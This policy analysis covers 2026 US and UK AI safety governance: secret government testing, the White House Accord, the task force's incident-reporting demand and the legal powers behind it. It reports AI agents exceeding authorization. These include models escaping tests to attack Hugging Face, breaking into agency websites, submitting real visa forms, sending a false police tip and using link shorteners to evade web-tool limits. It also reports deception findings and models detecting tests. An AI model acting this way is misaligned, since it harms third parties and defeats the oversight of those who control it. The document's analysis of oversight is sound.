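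There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model to score well on a published test, or to stay just below the threshold, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. Those concerns don't apply to the procedure, because the government could publish who examines a model, how long a review usually takes and how a developer can dispute a result without revealing any test questions.

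### A tester that can publish but cannot stop a release

The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, also depends on companies for early access, but it publishes some of its findings. On September 28, 2026, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, the institute reported that the model carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without permission. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software so that the damage spreads to everyone who installs it.

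OpenAI's own results were more reassuring. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report published with the model, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at respecting security limits and staying within its authorized tasks. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 OpenAI coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI also gave both models impossible tasks with neighboring servers within reach. Sol probed those servers in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

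Both sets of results can be correct. A model might behave well on ordinary coding work and badly in a scenario where an attack is the easiest way to finish the job. OpenAI warned that its results were harder to interpret because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. The British finding shows that a model can do better than its predecessor on its developer's tests and still attack without permission in another tester's. It doesn't show how often Astra would attack real software.

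A customer could use that information to decide what access to give Astra, and OpenAI could use it to train a better model. But the institute could not have held back the release even if it had known the result on September 2. Publishing results influences companies mostly through embarrassment and commercial pressure, and has the most effect when a company's customers read the report.

Government testers can cause harm themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its safeguards turned off. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute later tightened its security. CAISI also tests models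 with their safeguards removed, so a law that required more government testing would have to require secure laboratories too.

### The argument over informal testing

Informal testing can start quickly. The June 2026 order produced a testing framework in about two months, while the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose Biden's reporting rule, which never took effect. CAISI also wrote its agreements flexibly so it could respond to new developments, which matters because a model's abilities can change greatly between versions. A statute that named particular tests in 2024 would probably have missed some of the hacking abilities that worried officials in 2026.

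Supporters can also point out that companies have given CAISI unreleased models without safeguards, which are among their most sensitive products. Companies might be slower to do this, or involve lawyers as well as engineers, if CAISI could fine them. Nobody has good evidence on how large that effect would be. The European AI Office, which can seek fines, had to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after it found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, but it had held those powers for only a few months.

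However, the developer that most needs testing can decline it. CAISI's agreements covered five companies in May 2026, and a sixth with an equally capable model would have had no duty to submit it for testing. The next president could also end the testing without congressional approval or a rulemaking.

Secrecy makes unequal treatment harder to detect. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that officials were targeting the company, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In September Lutnick said the government trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked." Two days later the Pentagon still called the company a "supply chain risk," although a federal judge had struck down that label in August as unlawful retaliation. Both may have had good reasons, but a developer can't learn from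 these statements what it has to do to pass.

The Next Web argued that secret benchmarks and thresholds, combined with the 30-day window, amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. This overstates the June order, which lets any developer opt out, but it better describes the whole system after June 12, when developers had to consider the order and the export controls together. A formal license would at least come with a published standard and, usually, a way to appeal. Developers got neither, and the public got no assurance that anyone had tested a given model.

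After the standoff, Anthropic wrote that the rules "should be codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers. It has an obvious interest in its competitors facing the same reviews, but its complaint about uncertainty is fair, since it lost its main product for almost three weeks under an order that nobody else could read.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made a milder version of the same case in September. He said it was good that the administration was doing some testing informally, and that he would "like to put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that his bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department run a testing program. It was one of several safety proposals that had not reached a vote. Later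 that month the White House got six companies to promise to hire private auditors. This adds a second set of examiners but still relies on the companies' consent.

Congress could make testing mandatory without giving officials the power to block releases. It could require every developer above a certain threshold to submit its models, give the testers a fixed number of days, and require them to publish a summary with the dangerous details removed. The summaries would give outsiders a record to check, but a developer could still release a model after seeing an alarming result. To address that, Congress would have to decide whether officials may stop a release, and on what evidence, instead of leaving the Commerce Department to improvise with export law.

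## The White House Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump had lunch at the White House with about 20 technology executives and investors. That day, six companies signed a promise to put their frontier models through "four layers of controls and audits," and Trump also signed it. He published the text as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the document itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Over the previous several months, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' computers.

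### The incidents before the meeting

The best known of these break-ins was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes others that came to light in September. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Around the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US capital markets, and of the Commerce Department, whose CAISI office tests OpenAI's models for the government.

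Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions at the two American agencies. OpenAI had not noticed them but then confirmed them. The company learned of the Australian intrusion in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later it published a list of incidents alongside its own reporting rules and left out the Australian case. OpenAI admitted to another intrusion on September 20, weeks after it had announced new safeguards.

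The New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that some OpenAI employees had complained to management, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. According to Görgen's summary of that report, they were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

Other signers had problems too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorization, and that Meta had disclosed a testing incident.

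By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down, within days of an Anthropic researcher resigning with a warning about the threat to humanity. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading developers could have slowed down alone at any time. Competition discouraged them from doing so, so their proposals relied on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. Trump opposed the idea.

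*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, about six weeks before the congressional elections. In the poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

OpenAI also made safety decisions of its own. On September 28, the day before the lunch, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying inside authorized tasks. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public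 until it could "make confident safety decisions."

The shelving is good evidence that a company can hold back a model when no law requires it to. But OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests, and a competitor whose model had the same results could have released it.

### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Musk's company had become part of SpaceX, so Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists it as SpaceXAI, and later White House statements list SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI while Altman spoke at the company's developer conference. Employees quoted in the Times report had said Brockman was responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

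All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 White House commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies that signed those commitments did not sign the Accord, the largest being Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft had a testing agreement with CAISI, while Amazon had none as of May 2026.

### What the page contains

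The Accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. The four layers are:

1. **Internal controls.** Companies monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," which is plainly a response to the summer's incidents.

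2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working and that someone fixes any problems.

3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended."

4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and it ensures that the company fixes what they find.

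Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, signs the accord. It builds a sealed test environment to keep its agents off the internet. The internal team finds that an agent can get out through a badly configured server, and engineers close the gap. Six months later an outside auditor finds a second gap. The board committee reads the auditor's report and tells Larkfield's managers to deal with it. If everyone does their part properly, Larkfield's tests become safer, but people outside the company may never hear about either gap.

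The commitment is weaker than some early reports suggested. Webindia123's wire story *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says the document "mandates" the four layers. Mascellino's account correctly reports that companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" implement them, which is advice to a whole industry. The signers go further only in the Accord's last sentence, where they write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this." That makes the Accord a promise by six companies, but it creates no legal duty.

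In the same closing passage, the signers write that "over time" it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." They give no date or condition for doing so, and say they will implement the steps whether or not the law requires them. An AI safety bill failed to pass the Senate on the day they signed.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The Accord contains no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. It gives the government no right to review a company's controls and does not require companies to publish their audits. It also omits the promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below a set threshold. An auditor could tell Larkfield's board that its newest model keeps breaking out of tests, and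 Larkfield could release the model the next day without clearly violating the Accord. The Accord also does not commit anyone to the slower pace that several of the signers had asked for two weeks earlier.

### "Morally binding"

After lunch, Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. He called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The comparison is poor because courts can enforce a constitution but not a purely moral obligation. In practice, the phrase means that a company that breaks its word will deserve blame and may receive it.

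Trump seemed to doubt that outside inspection could work. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He said the government would "nab" people who misused AI, and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies mostly investigate or respond to threats and crimes, and do not routinely examine a company's safety controls. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not explain what they would be.

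Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. The administration uses it for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord's title does not mean that the companies have built such a system. According to Görgen, the order defines the term the way federal law already defines artificial intelligence. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition to Congress.

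The order binds agencies, but it governs only their vocabulary and what the adviser must propose. It gives companies no safety duties.

### The task force and the December deadlines

At the driveway press conference, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members. Five days later, on October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force of government officials (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, who joined the administration as the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who joined as head of the federal personnel office.

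Ferguson's place on the task force is notable because the FTC, which he chairs, has power over deceptive business practices. Trump may have left the agency off the list he gave on the driveway, but Ferguson now helps lead the group that asks companies how they will keep the Accord.

The SI Force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. It had already demanded incident reports from AI companies. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes that demand to an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The charter gave the task force 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and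 critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses that could be civilian or military; and "model control and accountability."

On December 3 the task force met the six signers, who agreed to the Accord's first deadlines. The White House published the deadlines that evening on one of its social media accounts. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists all five.

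| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | External auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal controls |
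| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Board committee |

These dates make the Accord easier to check. In September, a company could have kept claiming indefinitely that it was working on an audit. From January 1, anyone can ask for the name of its auditor, but the company doesn't have to answer, because the roadmap is the only item on the list that the companies agreed to announce.

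The accord sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for starting or finishing the audit. Larkfield could hire a firm on December 31, spend a year negotiating what the firm may see, and still meet the deadline. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards to audit. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the end of January, when an auditor hired on December 31 would have had 31 days to examine highly complex software. At that first meeting, most committees will probably have to rely on what the company's own staff tell them.

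The word "aim" gives companies another loophole, since a company that tries to arrange a board meeting and fails has still aimed to hold one. The deadlines are as voluntary as the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding."

### Can a company-paid auditor be independent?

The summer's incidents are a good reason for outside scrutiny. OpenAI's monitoring missed the intrusions at the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and independent researchers found them. An auditor with access to the company's records might have found them earlier. A board committee could also have given worried employees someone to approach when their managers put the release schedule first. Whether the Accord's auditors can find such problems depends on who pays them, what they measure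 and who reads their reports.

Each company will hire its own auditor, so presumably it will also pay the auditor and decide whether to keep it. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose the client. Only six companies signed, so a specialized audit firm could depend on one of them for much of its income.

Letting companies pay still has advantages. They have the money, and a developer may be more willing to show an unreleased model to a firm that has signed a confidentiality agreement than to a government office. Public companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but that system has protections that the Accord lacks. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress set up a board to write auditing standards and inspect audit firms, and limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Investors can also read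 the audited accounts.

There is good experimental evidence that the method of payment matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

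A generous judgment that an AI company's monitoring is adequate is much harder to catch than a false pollution reading, which someone can check by measuring again. I therefore expect auditors of AI companies to be at least as tempted to be lenient as the auditors of Gujarati factories were, though well-known audit firms may have more reputation to lose. The six signers could pay auditors from a central fund and assign them at random without waiting for Congress, since they have already agreed to meet regularly about standards.

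The standard that auditors will apply is a bigger weakness. They are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what it intends. Suppose Larkfield aims to detect 80% of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment. If the auditor runs 200 attempts and Larkfield's monitors catch 164, or 82%, Larkfield passes, although 36 attempts went undetected. A more careful company that aims for 99% and catches 196 of 200, or 98%, fails.

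Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes this objection in general terms in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines do not solve this problem, because the "minimum internal standards" due in January are internal to each company.

A shared standard may come from the industry. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would define, among other things, how companies should report incidents. Nobody has announced whether it will be connected to the Accord. A common standard would at least stop Larkfield from passing with 82% while a better company failed with 98%,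 but companies would still be writing the standard that applies to them.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee. The signers write that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but neither group has a right to see the auditor's findings. Independent directors can be useful readers, especially if managers have been hiding problems, but at some companies they have limited power to resist the person in charge. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board.

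Companies have a fair reason to keep some findings private, because a report that explains how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape. They could still publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit, the number of serious problems and how many remain unfixed. California's SB 53 may make some information public anyway, because a company that uses its Accord auditor for the law's risk assessments would have to disclose some of the auditor's work.

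### Supporters and critics

The administration presented the Accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Huang told reporters that safety and innovation do not conflict, because "safety is how trust is earned."

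Huang's argument has some merit. A bank or hospital will not give an agent access to its systems if it thinks the agent might attack someone else's, so developers lose business when their models misbehave. But this pressure works only to the extent that customers can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one. If the audits stay private, a company with excellent controls has trouble proving it, since a company with bad controls can also advertise that it has an auditor.

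Some support came from people who generally dislike regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics think promises cannot fix the companies' incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the harm would take "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics." On this view, a company that pays little of the cost when its agent breaks into a hospital will spend too little on preventing it, even if it has many committees. Görgen objects that the government gave authority over the models to companies that had just failed to contain them.

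The companies' political ties give critics another reason to doubt that the government will press hard. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. This doesn't prove that donations shaped the Accord, and the administration had shown that it was willing to be harsh with at least one signer when it shut down Anthropic's models for more than two weeks that summer.

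Amodei signed the Accord but stressed that it was only "a start," and said that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called it "a start," but the two may have had different next steps in mind. The day before the lunch, Amodei had brought John Thune, the Senate majority leader, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks, so his next step was apparently legislation. Zuckerberg said only that the Accord would not be the last thing the companies did.

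The critics are right about the accord's text, which leaves nearly every important decision to the companies. Sacks's claim that the companies are accepting responsibility is harder to judge before any auditor has reported. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the claim, though OpenAI's handling of the Medicare intrusion counts against it.

### The Accord and the five questions

The Accord imposes no legal duty, and everyone who checks a company's compliance works for that company or for a firm it hires. The SI Force can ask about progress but has no right under the Accord to see an audit, and each company decides whether to publish its own.

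The penalty is less simple, because other laws could give the promises some force. If Larkfield told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when there had been no audit, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Ferguson would then be acting against a company whose promises the SI Force had helped to arrange. The Accord could also matter in negligence cases if outside audits become the normal practice against which courts judge a developer.

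OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack when it signed. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the class action under California's computer fraud law, which applies whether or not a company has made any promises. Plaintiffs in such a case could try to obtain audit reports as evidence, and a company whose board had read about a danger and ignored it would be in serious legal trouble. Boards therefore have a strong reason to act on bad reports, but companies also have a reason to ask for narrow audits and cautious wording.

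The promises have no end date, so they could outlast Trump's presidency. The next president could dissolve the SI Force on the first day, leaving nobody in government to ask the companies about their deadlines. The internal teams and board committees might survive anyway, since companies rarely want to explain to investors why they abolished a safety committee. Audit contracts are easier to drop, because a company can let one expire.

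## The October 2026 demand for incident reports and the powers behind it

On October 9, 2026, ten days after six companies signed the Accord, the leaders of the SI Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote, but they cited no law and named no penalty. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name.

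### What Anthropic had disclosed

Anthropic had been testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form, which was open to anyone, on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been hacked. In a separate incident in July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

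Other cases were closer to a break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the same day, sorts them into four groups. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't tell whether a model ran commands on a government server. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins it reported in July and September. The SI Force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems."

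Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police, who heard about the false tip in early October, complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring could have shortened it by the whole summer, while a duty to report immediately would have shortened it by a week or two at most.

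### What the task force issued

The task force made the demand in a press statement to Axios, not in an executive order, a presidential memorandum or an agency rule. It applied to all AI companies, with no minimum size or computing threshold. They were to report "incidents involving their models," a phrase the task force did not define. Read literally, it could include a chatbot giving a customer bad tax advice.

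"Immediately" is also unclear, because the task force did not specify whether the deadline runs from the incident or from the company's discovery of it. It told Anthropic to inform the public and the organizations involved, but did not name an office for other companies to report to. It told them to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, repair any damage and add safeguards against a repeat.

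To support its authority to make the demand, the task force called reporting "a critical national security obligation" and mentioned Trump's "memorandum of understanding" with the leading AI companies, apparently the Accord. This is a weak basis for a duty on the whole industry, because only six companies signed the Accord and none of its four layers requires a report to the government.

A company that stayed silent on October 10 therefore broke no duty created by the statement, and no agency could fine it for ignoring the statement. Even an executive order needs a statute or a constitutional power behind it to bind a private company, and a press statement can hardly do more. The task force's warning that delays "will not be tolerated" may have had more effect than the legal argument. The same government buys AI models, controls their export and investigates their makers, and in June it had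 forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Gold described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

### What happened next

The task force had demanded reports before it had a system for receiving them. On October 15 it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of its vice chairs, in charge of designing one. The system was meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a Bloomberg report that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

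The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications seem to fit this definition. It excludes cases in which an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the outsider is the main cause.

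The agencies also defined near-misses and set up channels for reporting them. They asked developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. This is much more useful than the October 9 statement, which sounded compulsory but included no definitions. However, companies do not have to follow the later guidance.

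CISA helped write the guidance but had no place on the task force (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Congress had chosen the agency in 2022 to collect reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

By November the administration was trying a gentler approach, at least with the victims of attacks. On November 12, the task force discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software vendor Emergent, claims that officials also urged agencies to limit AI companies' liability for 12 months. Reuters is the better source, and it mentions only infrastructure providers.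 Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) adds that the law behind cyber information-sharing was due to expire in December.

The fear of legal consequences is reasonable. An honest report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that this information is useful to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, and also to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A government that threatens companies for reporting late, but doesn't protect those that report promptly, gives them a reason to investigate less thoroughly.

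Companies had also been slow to disclose more serious incidents. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fischer and Presta, who describe that case, concluded on November 30 that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance think tank GovAI, adds that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and the developers themselves. This suggests that existing reporting rules elsewhere also have gaps.

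### Deceptive promises

Several older federal powers could make the demand partly enforceable. Suppose that on June 1 an agent built by Larkfield, the imaginary developer, escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's appointment system for a day. Larkfield finds out on June 20 and tells nobody until August 20.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. If Larkfield's website promises to notify organizations within 72 hours of discovering that its agents broke into their systems, Larkfield missed its June 23 deadline by 58 days. The FTC could argue that the promise misled customers who relied on it when they chose Larkfield.

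The penalty would probably be mild at first, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. It can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires the company to do what it promised and perhaps submit to outside assessments. If Larkfield then broke the order, it could face fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

If Larkfield had promised nothing about incidents, the FTC would have no broken promise to cite. The October 9 statement would not count as one, because the words are the government's, not Larkfield's. OpenAI, which published its own reporting rules in September, is more exposed to such a claim than a competitor that has published none. As with California's law, heavy use of this power could lead companies to promise less.

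The FTC can also act against unfair practices when a company has broken no promise. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue Wyndham, a hotel company, over weak data security that had exposed customers' payment details. The FTC could bring a similar case against Larkfield over careless testing. It would have to show substantial harm to consumers, which is plausible for canceled hospital appointments but hard to establish for 20 unprocessed visa forms.

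### Conditions on federal contracts

The government can require reports from companies that want its business. Defense Department contract clauses already require many contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovery. Those clauses mainly protect defense information on contractors' own systems, but the department could write a similar clause requiring contractors to report AI agents that escape their limits.

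If Larkfield had signed such a contract, it would have owed the department a report by June 23. The department could cancel the contract over the missed deadline. If Larkfield had also falsely certified its compliance to get paid, the government could sue for up to three times what it had lost, plus penalties. But a developer that sold nothing to the government would owe no report, and officials generally could not add a major new duty to an existing contract without the company's agreement.

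The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how far the government can go when a supplier refuses its terms. The two sides had negotiated for months over the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued that day, said the company had not yet heard directly from the department or the White House about the state of the talks.

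The designation could hurt Anthropic more than losing a contract would, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon and might drop Claude altogether if they thought they would lose that work by using it. In a March 5 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that the department could not restrict a contractor's uses of Claude, or dealings with Anthropic, that were unrelated to the contractor's defense work. He linked to a statute that lets the department exclude risky suppliers from contracts for national security systems. The statute defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system.

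That definition fits a foreign manufacturer that might hide a back door in a radio, but it poorly fits an American company that openly asks for two limits in a contract. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy called the designation "a legally dubious power play." A federal judge struck it down as unlawful in August.

Under the ruling, the government can still choose its suppliers and bargain hard, and the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude. But the government cannot use a security label to punish a company for disagreeing with it. If the Pentagon gave Larkfield the same label for hiding the hospital break-in, it would have a better argument than it had against Anthropic, because a supplier that conceals security failures is a real danger. It would still have to identify an adversary to justify the label.

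### The 2022 law on cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is the law that sounds closest to the October demand. It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. They must report ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena a company that does not report, and the Justice Department can go to court to enforce the subpoena.

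Congress left CISA to decide exactly which companies and incidents the law covers, and nobody has to report until a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and then aimed for May 2026.

Even a finished rule would probably not require Larkfield to report the hospital incident, because the law puts the duty on the organization that experiences an attack. If the hospital were covered and discovered the attack on June 2, it would have to report by June 5, possibly without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. Larkfield would know that from June 20, but it would have to report only if it were itself a covered company and had been attacked. It was the source of this attack, and its own systems may have suffered no harm.

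In their October guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA recognize this difference between an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system or its data, and a control incident, which originates with the AI system. Congress wrote the 2022 law for the targets of attacks, so extending it to developers whose agents attack others would take an amendment. Unlike the October demand, the law limits how regulators and plaintiffs can use the reports.

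### Computer-crime law

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" or exceed authorized access. An employee who told an agent to break into the hospital could go to prison. In the June 1 incident, however, Larkfield's engineers told the agent to complete a test, and no person intended it to enter the hospital's system. Prosecutors cannot charge the agent because it is not a person. Fischer and Presta note that this leaves no clearly responsible party.

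The case against Larkfield would be stronger if the company ran the same test again on July 1 without closing the gap. Prosecutors could then argue that Larkfield knew what was likely to happen. But knowing about a risk is usually considered recklessness, and the statute requires intentional access. The SI Force's accusation of "fraudulent use" is also hard to support, because criminal fraud normally requires intent to deceive.

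Larkfield's clearest criminal risk would come from lying about the incident. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to a federal agency about something important within the agency's responsibilities. If Michael's office asked Larkfield on July 15 whether any agent had escaped from a test, and an executive who knew about the hospital answered no, that answer could be a crime even though the break-in was not. Refusing to answer would be safer, because concealment is generally a crime under the same law only if the company has a legal duty to disclose, and the October statement created no such duty.

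### Florida's request

In September 2026 Florida asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Such an order would be binding because OpenAI could face contempt penalties for disobeying it. Florida would not need OpenAI's consent or a new law from Congress.

Florida would still have to show that OpenAI had violated, or was about to violate, an existing law, and that a ban on new development was a suitable remedy. A judge can't order safeguards just because they seem wise. Courts usually try to match an order to the harm, so if the harm came from one released product, OpenAI could argue that a ban on developing all future models went much too far. It could also object to a Florida judge controlling research done in other states.

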